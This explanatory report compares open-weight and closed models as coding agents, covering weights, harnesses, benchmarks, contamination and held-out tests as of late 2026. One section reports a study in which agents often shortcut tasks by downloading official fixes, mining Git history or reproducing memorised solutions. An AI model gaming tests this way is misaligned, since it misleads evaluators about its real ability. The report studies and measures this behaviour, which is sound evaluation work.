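# Open-weight and closed models for autonomous software engineering: access, customisation and the capability gap

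## What open-weight and closed models are, and how coding agents use them

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, editing code, running commands and reacting to the results. A programmer gives the agent a bug report or a feature request and gets back a change to the code minutes or hours later. The model may be open-weight or closed. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as those of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model, such as those of the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI, stays on machines its developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. Much of the software that runs agents works with either kind.

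### Weights, and what a user can do with them

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights are the numbers in the function that are set by training. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes them as the learned parameters that, combined with the model's architecture, turn an input into an output. Whatever the model has learned about Python or about reading an error message is stored in the weights. Someone who has the weights file and a program to run it has the model itself.

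The holder of the weights can run the model on their own hardware. OpenHands' *Open Models Are Closing the Coding Gap* points out that this keeps the source code and the agent's records on site. (OpenHands makes agent software that works with many models, so it has an interest in people switching.) The holder can also inspect the model by measuring what happens inside it while it works, whereas a customer of a service normally sees only the text it produces. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, such as a company's internal code, to change its behaviour or skills. On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced free tools for running the model and training it further. The holder can also keep their copy for as long as they like and, where the licence allows,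 pass it on, altered or not.

Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and that users can often strip out the guardrails meant to prevent misuse.

Customers of a closed model send text to it and receive text back. The owner sets the price, decides which version of the model responds, and can retire a model or close an account. The owner can also put other systems between the customer and the model, so the setup that handles a customer's requests can change from one request to the next. In tests for its *Kimi K3* model card, Moonshot AI found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks in one long coding test. In a fallback, the service passes the request to a different model, typically because a safety check has been triggered.

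Developers of open-weight models usually sell access to them as well, and set their own prices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek raised its list price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026. Unlike customers of a closed model, those who dislike the new price can move the same model to another host or run it themselves.

A model can also go from closed to open-weight. In late October 2026, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service only and promised to publish the weights on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), which it did. Until then, outsiders could test the model through the service but could not run it, alter it or measure its speed on their own machines.

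### Open weights are not open source

People use "open-source" and "open-weight" loosely. LMSYS called Kimi K3 an open-source model, but Moonshot AI describes it as "open-weight" in its model card and released it under a licence it wrote itself. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires much more than weights. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The definition holds that these freedoms mean little unless people also get what they need to modify the system properly, namely the parameters, the complete code used to train and run it, and what the definition calls "data information".

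To provide data information, the developer has to describe all the training data, including where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered, and say where others can get any of it that is available. The description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to include every file of training data, some of which it may have no right to share.

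Almost no leading developer publishes the data recipe that the definition requires. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for its September 2026 edition and found that none included one. In January 2025 the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, had already listed Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral among the well-known models that do not comply. Some developers release far more. The OSPO Alliance gave OLMo as an example of open-source AI, and Mozilla describes a Swiss national model, trained on public supercomputers, whose makers released the weights, data and training code together.

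A user who has only a model's weights can change the model but cannot rebuild it or look up what it was trained on. This matters when testing coding agents, because the weights do not settle whether the test's tasks or their solutions were in the training data, a problem known as contamination. Most open-weight models are about as opaque as closed ones on this point.

### One run on a bug report

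A model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around it that supplies tools, manages context (the text the model sees at each step) and controls when a run ends. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes a small harness whose core loop is about 100 lines of code and whose only tool is the command line.

A real bug report shows how the work divides. It concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces it as an example of a clear task. A user called a function named `kernS` on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` and got an error: the function had used a variable, `kern`, before any line had given it a value. With a small harness of this type, a run might go like this:

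1. The harness opens a copy of the SymPy code as it stood before the fix. It sends the model some standing instructions, which ask for a little reasoning and exactly one command in every reply, together with the bug report.
2. The model replies that it should find the function first, and writes a command that searches the code for `kernS`. Nothing has yet happened on the computer.
3. The harness picks the command out of the reply and runs it. It adds the output, a file name and a line number, to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
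4. The model asks to see the surrounding lines, and the harness returns them. They show that the function sets `kern` only under a certain condition but uses it regardless.
5. The model writes a short script that repeats the user's example. The harness runs it, and the same error comes back, so the model has reproduced the bug.
6. The model writes a command that edits the file, then asks for the script again and for some of SymPy's existing tests. If something fails, the failure comes back as text and the loop goes round again.
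7. The model issues an agreed finishing command. The harness stops and saves the difference between the old code and the new as a patch. Had the model wandered without finishing, a limit on steps or spending would have ended the run.

The model made every decision in this run, and the harness carried out every action on the computer. The run's trajectory is the full record of the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. Developers read trajectories to find out why a run failed, and use them to train other models. In this design, each step adds to the list of messages, and the model receives the entire list at the next step, according to the project page for *mini-swe-agent*. This is one reason a single bug fix can use what OpenHands estimates to be hundreds of thousands of input tokens.

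Larger harnesses do more, and some condense the conversation when it gets too long. Moonshot AI set that point at 300,000 tokens in one test of web research. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code come from the companies that make the models, so each company can tune its model and harness to work together. The harness's design can matter as much as the model. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 solved anything from 2.7% to 28.3% of one set of tasks, depending on the software around it. Any published result therefore measures a model and a harness together, and a test that runs each model in its own maker's harness partly compares the harnesses. For this reason, the maintainers of SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, run a separate "bash only" ranking that gives every model the same simple command-line set-up.

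### How hidden tests score a run

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses tests to score an agent's patch, so nobody has to read it. Its tasks come from the history of public Python projects, where a programmer fixed a reported problem and added tests along with the fix. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix. The code averages 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, while the human fix changes about 33 lines on average, so much of the difficulty lies in finding the right place to edit.

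After the run, the scoring program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent never saw. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so these tests show whether the patch solves the problem. The second group passed both before and after the human fix and shows whether the patch breaks anything else. The patch is scored as a success only if both groups pass. For the SymPy bug, the deciding test checks that `kernS` turns the user's text into the correct algebraic expression, which any sound repair would achieve.

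Some hidden tests can reject a correct repair. OpenAI describes a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user reported that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, the repair had to produce a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks for faults of this type. The screening removed 68.3% of them, which OpenAI itself thought was probably too many. The 500 tasks it kept became SWE-bench Verified.

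Even when the tests are hidden from the agent during a run, the model may have been trained on the issue reports and fixes in SWE-bench Verified, because they are on public websites. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives this as the reason the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. A held-out test uses unpublished tasks instead.

### Total and active parameters

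Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI says it uses 104 billion of them, about 3.7%, for each token. Like most very large models, it is a mixture of experts. Many of its layers contain a large number of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts to choose from and uses 16 per token, plus 2 that every token passes through. The share of parameters used is higher than the 1.8% that 16 out of 896 would suggest because some parts of the model process every token, whichever experts are selected.

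The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token needs, so Kimi K3 needs far less than its full size implies. Its memory needs depend on total parameters, because any of the experts may be used for the next token and all of them have to be ready. Moonshot AI stores most of the weights in a compressed form of about 4 bits each, which for 2.8 trillion parameters comes to at least 1.4 terabytes. The download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to the chip maker AMD (2026).

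No ordinary computer can hold that in working memory. The simplest set-up in *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, uses eight of the newest data-centre processors from Nvidia or AMD. According to the guide, the model "can barely fit" in a single Nvidia server of that class, and it needs at least sixteen of Nvidia's previous generation of chips. These are minimums, and OpenHands reported that Moonshot AI recommended 64 or more processors for a proper deployment. People who can download a model may therefore be unable to run it on their own computers, and many users of Kimi K3 will rent it from a host, much as they would a closed model.

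Smaller open-weight models can run on home computers. In August, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) introduced Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta designed for local use. At full precision it would need over 55 gigabytes of memory, but IT-Online reports that compression to about 4 bits per parameter brings the language model under 20 gigabytes, small enough for a good consumer graphics card. A claim about what "open models" can do on a coding task may refer to large models or small ones, and the difference matters to a reader who hopes to run one on a laptop.

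### The main developers in December 2026

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese: Moonshot AI's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen, Z.ai's GLM and the DeepSeek models. American ones include Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December (Amazon, 2026), and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The French company Mistral also releases open-weight models. The main developers of closed models are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta has published the weights of some Muse models but sells access to the larger Muse Wonder. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) judged Claude Fable 5.2 the leading closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro the leading open-weight one as of 3 December.

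Anyone choosing between open-weight and closed models, or deciding whether to release a strong coding model at all, faces three questions. How large is the capability gap, and is it the same on published tests as on tasks that were not in any model's training data? What does having the weights give users that a good hosted service would not? And what risks does a developer impose on others by publishing a model it cannot take back?

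## What public coding benchmarks show

The gap between open-weight and closed models depends heavily on the test. In the summer of 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 joined a public contest for building web pages and immediately ranked first, ahead of every closed model. In October, it scored 17.7% on a test of whether software maintainers would accept an agent's code, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%. The tests use different tasks and grading methods, and often run the models in different harnesses, so a gap on one test may not appear on another.

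### What the tests set and how they grade it

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, uses hidden tests to grade solutions, as SWE-bench Verified does. It has 731 tasks and covers JavaScript, TypeScript and Go as well as Verified's Python.

Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line and a task to complete there, and a hidden program checks the outcome. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, quotes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0. The agent has to rebuild part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, so that it runs at least 5,000 times faster. The hidden program compares the new library's answers with the original's on many kinds of network, then times it on pairs of networks with 300 nodes each. The instructions explain all of this, including which parts of NetworkX the agent can ignore. They leave little doubt about what the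 user wants, so the difficulty lies in doing the job.

Code can pass every test and still be something nobody wants to maintain, so FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a project's maintainers would merge an agent's change (add it to the project). According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Cognition recruited more than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects, who built tasks from their own code, spent over 40 hours on each and wrote down what they would require of a change. Cognition publishes the scores but keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination.

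Hidden tests check whether the patch works. Another check runs the agent's own tests against the original broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the problem. A scope check looks for changes to files that the agent had no reason to touch, and a language model reviews style and design. The maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop them merging the change. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

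The blockers can be demanding. In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function called `LOG_WARNING`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and the remaining lines directly to the error output. A user would see the same text, but the model still failed because if somebody later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, only the first line would go to the new destination. Reasonable programmers might disagree about whether an agent should get no marks for that, but a maintainer could well send the patch back.

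Version 2.0, released on 27 October 2026, has 43% more blockers than its predecessor and draws on 55% more projects. Its model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Cognition also added checks for thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in a neighbouring part of the code, a thorough agent would fix it in both places without being told.

*FrontierSWE (v2)*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a benchmark of 34 tasks, with up to 20 hours allowed for each. One task is to rewrite the version-control program Git in another programming language, and another is to train a weather-forecasting model. Each model attempts every task five times. Attempts are scored from 0 to 100%, and the headline figure is the average score.

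The Frontend Code Arena uses developers' votes instead of hidden tests. Its operator, LMArena, asks them to judge website and interface code without knowing which model wrote it, and converts their votes into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. A lead of 50 Elo points corresponds to winning about 57% of head-to-head votes. Voters can judge how a page looks and behaves, but their votes give little sign of whether its code would be easy to maintain.

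### Scores from July to November 2026

Many of the published scores come from companies with a stake in them. Cognition sells access to SWE-2, a model it trained from Kimi K3. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) compares the model with open-weight and closed rivals. Some of its figures may be the developers' own, because Kimi K3's 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 also appears in Mozilla's summer comparison, which Mozilla labels "mostly vendor-run". The scores for Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, are from Moonshot AI's own tests, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The team behind the programming language Kotlin also keeps a ranking of agents on Kotlin tasks, last updated on 20 November.

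The table gives the best open-weight and closed results in each comparison. It excludes SWE-2, a closed model built on an open-weight one. DeepSWE has 113 original tasks in five languages.

| Test | Date (2026) | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend Code Arena | July–August | Kimi K3, 1,679 Elo (first place) | Below Kimi K3 | Mozilla, from LMArena votes |
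| FrontierSWE, before v2 | July–August | Kimi K3, 81.2 | Claude Fable 5, 86.6 | Mozilla, mostly developer-run |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | September | Kimi K3, 88.3% | Claude Fable 5.1, 91.4% | Cognition |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | September | Kimi K3, 68.5% | GPT-6 Astra, 74.1% | Cognition |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65.7% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66.4% | Moonshot AI, developer-run |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | October | Kimi K3, 44.2% | Claude Opus 5.5, 54.6% | Cognition |
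| FrontierCode 2.0 | October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.3% | Claude Opus 5.5, 45.5% | Cognition |
| Kotlin tasks | November | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 67.7% | Claude Opus 5.5, 75.3% | Kotlin |

Several current models are too recent for these comparisons. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only days before FrontierCode 2.0, and Cognition's launch table lists Kimi K3 instead. Amazon's Ergo is even newer. Cognition does say that open models are far behind on the new test, Western ones even more so than Chinese ones. Among closed models, Anthropic reported 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 for its newer Claude Fable 5.2 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra.

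The gap disappears in front-end work. Kimi K3 led the Arena overall and in six of its seven categories. The evidence that the gap grows with the length of the job is weaker. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 was half a point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (88.3 against 88.8) and 5.4 points behind Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE. The gap is wider on FrontierSWE, but the two tests differ in much more than length.

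The gap is widest on mergeable code, and its size has varied a lot. When FrontierCode came out in June, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, scored 16% on the 100 hardest tasks, a little under half of Claude Opus 4.8's 34.3%. By October, Kimi K3 was scoring about four fifths as high as the leader on version 1.1. On version 2.0, the best open-weight model in Cognition's table then scored only about two fifths as high as the leader. The versions use different grading, so these fractions are only a rough guide, but they suggest that open-weight models gain on the leaders while a test is current and fall back when a harder one replaces it.

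Most closed models also scored lower on version 2.0. xAI's Grok 4.7 dropped from 47.6% to 28.6%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon from 47.5% to 26.3% and Meta's Muse Wonder from 47.0% to 24.3%. Muse Wonder is only five points ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The largest gap in Cognition's table is between Anthropic and OpenAI and all the other developers, open or closed.

The scoring rule probably accounts for some of the spread. Suppose one agent meets each blocker 98% of the time and another 95% of the time, and that their failures are independent. With ten blockers per task, the first agent meets all of them on 82% of tasks and the second on 60%. With fourteen, the figures are 75% and 49%. A modest difference in reliability becomes a large difference in score, and each extra blocker adds to it. The rule is reasonable, since one serious fault is enough for a real maintainer to reject a patch. But an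 agent with less than half the score of another may be nearly as good at each separate part of the work.

### Why near-parity on SWE-bench Verified proves little

In February 2026, OpenAI judged that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, partly because of contamination and partly because many of the hidden tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

The two faults make each other worse. Faulty tests limit how high an agent can score without having memorised the original fixes. Once the leading models can solve nearly all the fair tasks, most of the remaining tasks are faulty, so better models can score only slightly higher and results cluster below the limit. A model that has memorised the original fix can exceed the limit because it can reproduce the exact function name or error message that a faulty test requires. A small difference between top scores may therefore reflect either memorisation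 or skill.

Models with similar scores near the top of a benchmark can still differ widely on harder tasks. In Cognition's September table, Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9%. On the harder version 4, they scored 21.5% and 57.9% respectively.

A high score on single bug reports is also weak evidence that a model can handle larger jobs. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-EVO* from the release notes of seven Python projects. In each of its 48 tasks, the agent must update a project from one published version to the next, which on average means editing 21 files and passing 874 tests. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified but 22.9% of SWE-EVO. It ran in a different harness on each, and agents on SWE-EVO had to stop after 100 steps, so the size of the jobs may not explain the whole drop. The best of the 18 models tested on SWE-EVO, GPT-5.4, solved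 25%.

A patch that passes SWE-bench Verified may still be poor. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in experiments cited by Lu and colleagues that human maintainers would often reject patches from high-scoring models.

Harder tests help for a while. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Moonshot AI's October tests, about three times Kimi K3's score in Cognition's table the month before. Different test set-ups are unlikely to explain the gap, because GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same in both (57.9% and 58.2%). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, warned that nobody outside the company could check the launch figures until the weights came out. But according to 凤凰网, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis had already run Terminal-Bench 4.0 and got 67%, the highest score on its list at the time.

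The jump was real in that an outside tester could reproduce it, but its cause is less clear. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in having had far more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Maier reports that this covered hundreds of types of task. The model may have become a much better programmer, or it may have practised on tasks that closely resemble Terminal-Bench. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that developers can easily raise their scores on public benchmarks by training on similar tasks. A score on FrontierCode 2.0, which has private tasks and different grading, would help to separate the two explanations.

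Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis also describe a benchmark lead that did not carry over to daily work. They combined four tests of agents, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, and found that Kimi K3 may come out ahead of Claude Fable 5, but their own staff still preferred Fable. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products around the model and largely to benchmarks being a weak guide to real work. One firm's preferences are thin evidence, but SemiAnalysis had reason to take the benchmark seriously because it had produced most of the scores itself.

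### Agents that look up the answer

Agents can also pass a test by finding the solution instead of working it out. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), at the chip maker Nvidia, measured how common this is in *Shortcutting the Fix*. They sorted the shortcuts into four types:

- downloading the official fix, or a newer version of the code, from the internet
- digging later changes out of the project's local Git history, the record of its past versions
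- writing out the fix from memory of the training data
- anything else, such as searching the computer for a newer copy of the software

The researchers ran three open-weight models in the small harness mini-swe-agent, with three attempts at every task. They used two sets of tasks, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 problems in nine programming languages. Half the runs used the harness's ordinary instructions, and the other half added a paragraph telling the agent to construct its own solution and not to use official fixes, later history or memorised code. The researchers ran everything both with and without internet access. They had already removed future changes from the Git history, so the agents should not have been able to look up fixes there.

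Three language models read each trajectory and voted on whether the agent had tried a shortcut and whether the shortcut had helped. On a sample that people also checked, the models and the people agreed 87.8% of the time about attempts and 82.3% about successes. One weakness is that the three judges were also the models being tested.

With ordinary instructions and internet access, the agents tried a shortcut in 61% to 90% of their runs on SWE-bench Multilingual. The table shows how this affected their scores.

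| Model | Score, ordinary instructions | Score, no internet | Score, told to work independently | Runs solved with the help of a shortcut, ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 35.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 72.1% |

Scores fell by only 7 to 13 points when the agents had to do their own work, a smaller drop than the last column might suggest. The agents could evidently have solved most of the tasks on which they took shortcuts, and took them because they were available. Looking things up also seems to account for more than half of Qwen's lead over DeepSeek, which was nine points with ordinary instructions and 3.5 points when both worked independently.

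On DeepSWE, the agents tried shortcuts about as often but gained much less from them. Shortcuts contributed to between 3% and 8% of runs, and telling the agents to work independently changed scores by less than six points, sometimes raising them. This is probably because the tasks are original, so there is no official fix to download. The smaller effect of shortcuts is a reason to trust Kimi K3's 68.5% on DeepSWE more than a similar score on a test made from old bug reports.

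Ludwig and colleagues tested no closed models, so their results can't show whether shortcuts inflate open-weight scores more than closed ones. There is no obvious reason why shortcuts would do so. The study does show that a ten-point gap between two published scores could arise entirely because one tester allowed internet access and the other blocked it.

Some testers now guard against this. The original set-up of SWE-bench Pro let the agent read a project's full history, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The centre replaced that history with a single entry and blocked access to GitHub, the site that hosts most of the projects. FrontierCode 1.1 lets agents use the internet but gives zero to runs in which the agent consulted a source containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. SWE-bench Pro scores from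 before and after such fixes are not comparable, and published tables seldom include the version a developer used.

### Could harnesses explain the pattern?

These benchmarks often run closed models in harnesses built by the models' own developers. On the Kotlin ranking, the Claude models run in Claude Code and the leading GPT models in Codex, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash run in OpenCode, a general-purpose harness. Epoch AI notes that FrontierCode 1.1 also used several harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, Devin and mini-swe-agent.

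Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference the harness makes in *Beyond the Model*. They took five Qwen and five DeepSeek models of increasing strength and ran each in both the minimal mini-swe-agent and the much more elaborate OpenCode. (They describe both families as open-weight, but Epoch AI lists the strongest Qwen in the study, Qwen3.7-Max, as available only through a service.)

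On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the elaborate harness helped stronger models less. It added about six points for the weakest Qwen model and 2.7 for the strongest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without. Fixing a reported bug follows a fairly standard routine, and the study suggests that a strong model can manage that routine with simple tools, perhaps because developers have trained it on many similar tasks.

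ProgramBench gave the opposite result. Its tasks require the agent to write a program from scratch that behaves like an existing one, which the agent can run. The strongest models did better in OpenCode than in mini-swe-agent, but weaker models got no consistent benefit. Across all 200 tasks, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-swe-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1, 52.5 and 52.8. The models ran without extended reasoning and with a limit of 300 steps instead of the usual 1,000, so the gains might differ in normal use.

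The researchers then built their own harness from mini-swe-agent, adding one component at a time to see where the gains came from. Proper tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points for Qwen and 3.5 for DeepSeek. Helper agents with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 and 4.5. Compressing the conversation to save tokens lowered both models' scores by four or five points, apparently because it discarded details needed later. All the components together added 7.4 and 6.2 points.

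One of the test programs was jq, a data-processing tool. In mini-swe-agent, the agent ran 133 experiments on the original program and then passed only 25% of the tests. With the extra structure of the fuller harness, it ran 43 experiments and passed 68%. Part of a model's apparent ability on a long task comes from the harness steering it away from wasted effort.

Moving from a minimal harness to a good one added six to nine points on ProgramBench for the two strongest models. A difference that large could explain nearly all of the ten-point gap on FrontierCode 1.1, if the open-weight models ran in a minimal harness and the closed ones did not. The difference between one good harness and another was much smaller. Claude Code beat OpenCode by 0.7 points with Qwen and 0.3 with DeepSeek, so the harness is unlikely to explain the 7.6-point gap on the Kotlin ranking. Claude models may benefit more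 from Claude Code than other models do, but Hu and colleagues did not test that.

On this evidence, the 26-point gap on FrontierCode 2.0 is too big for harnesses alone to explain. Even in the public SWE-bench Verified rankings, where older models ran in harnesses of very uneven quality, the largest difference Hu and colleagues found between harnesses running the same model was 19.4 points. Harnesses might account for a third of the FrontierCode gap. The rest is more likely to come from the models, particularly from how well they work out what a maintainer wants but has not said. Front-end contests depend much less on that ability because voters can see the result.

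Running every model in the same harness, as FrontierSWE v2 does, is the cleanest way to compare the models themselves. But it leaves out whatever Anthropic has gained by designing Claude and Claude Code to work together, and a customer who pays for Claude normally gets both.

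## What held-out tests show

Public benchmarks may misjudge the gap between open-weight and closed models, because the models may have seen the tasks before and testers often run them in different harnesses. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tried to avoid both problems by running every model in the same harness on a programming test it has never published. On that test, the best open-weight models CAISI had tested by July 2026 scored 34 to 36 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified they were within eight points of it.

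### How CAISI runs the models

The fullest results are in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model from June. CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so it knew which model it was testing and the developer never saw the tasks. It used a version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers.

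CAISI reached the closed models over the internet, as a customer would, but without the safeguards that ordinary customers get, so that refusals would not lower the models' scores. One of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, never had a general release. Anthropic offered only limited access to it, for trusted security teams, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

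Every model ran in the same simple harness, the ReAct agent included in the testing toolkit Inspect. In this setup, the model repeatedly reasons, calls a tool and reads the result.

In PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test, an agent must rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language. For example, it might have to turn a Python program that converts dates into a Rust program that gives the same output for every input. CAISI then runs hidden test cases on the new program and reports the highest percentage it passed. A port that handles most inputs correctly therefore earns most of the marks, whereas a patch on SWE-bench Verified normally succeeds or fails as a whole.

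CAISI also runs 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which was the only software test in its late 2025 evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 56.2%, against 66.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 63.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

### Two software tests side by side

The first five rows of the table come from the July assessment. The last two come from a May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in which CAISI rounded the scores and gave no error bars for individual tests.

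| Model | Type | SWE-bench Verified (public), % | PortBench (unpublished), % | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 26.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 29.8 |
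| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 79 | 60 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 73 | 41 | 32 |

The error bars are standard errors, and as a rule of thumb, chance can move a score by up to twice that amount. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are too close to rank on either test. GLM-5.2's 19-point deficit to Claude Opus 4.8 on PortBench and its 36-point deficit to GPT-5.5 are unlikely to be due to chance, since they are about three and seven times the combined standard error of the scores being compared.

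Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding at its release, but found it significantly weaker on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

Both open-weight and closed models in the table can score much lower on private tests than on public ones. GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper closed model, has almost exactly the same pair of scores as the two open-weight models, and Claude Opus 4.8 loses 26 points. Only GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview avoid a large drop.

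Drops in points can also mislead, since a point is harder to gain near the top of a scale. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, allow a fairer comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.8's odds are about 6.8 (87.1 to 12.9) and GLM-5.2's are about 3.0. Claude's odds are 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, while GPT-5.5's are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified and 5 times on PortBench. By this measure, GLM-5.2 falls much further behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench's unpublished tasks but no further behind Claude Opus 4.8, although PortBench's error bars are wide enough to hide a moderate change.

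### Putting every test on one scale

CAISI also combines each model's results in mathematics, science, security and other fields into a single score. It uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who answered questions of varying difficulty. A plain average gives every question equal weight, but *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that questions nearly every model passes or fails do little to distinguish between models.

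CAISI uses the simplest version, which has one parameter for each question. Every model has an ability, θ, and every task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model's ability equals the task's difficulty, θ − δ is zero and p is one half. p approaches 1 when ability is well above difficulty and 0 when it is well below. Only the results of the attempts are known at the start, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid of results. In May, the grid covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

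For publication, CAISI stretches the ability scale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task. In May, CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a lead of 460 points. The lead converts to odds as follows:

1. Divide 460 by 400 to get 1.15, and raise 10 to that power. The result is about 14, so GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times as high on any given task.
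2. Take a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. Its odds are 1 to 1, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's are 1 to 14.
3. Odds of 1 to 14 mean one success in about 15 attempts, or roughly 7%.

Using the formula directly gives the same answer. A lead of 460 points is 2.65 units of θ, and σ(−2.65) is 0.066. Each score has a 95% margin of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the odds ratio could range from about 11 to 18.

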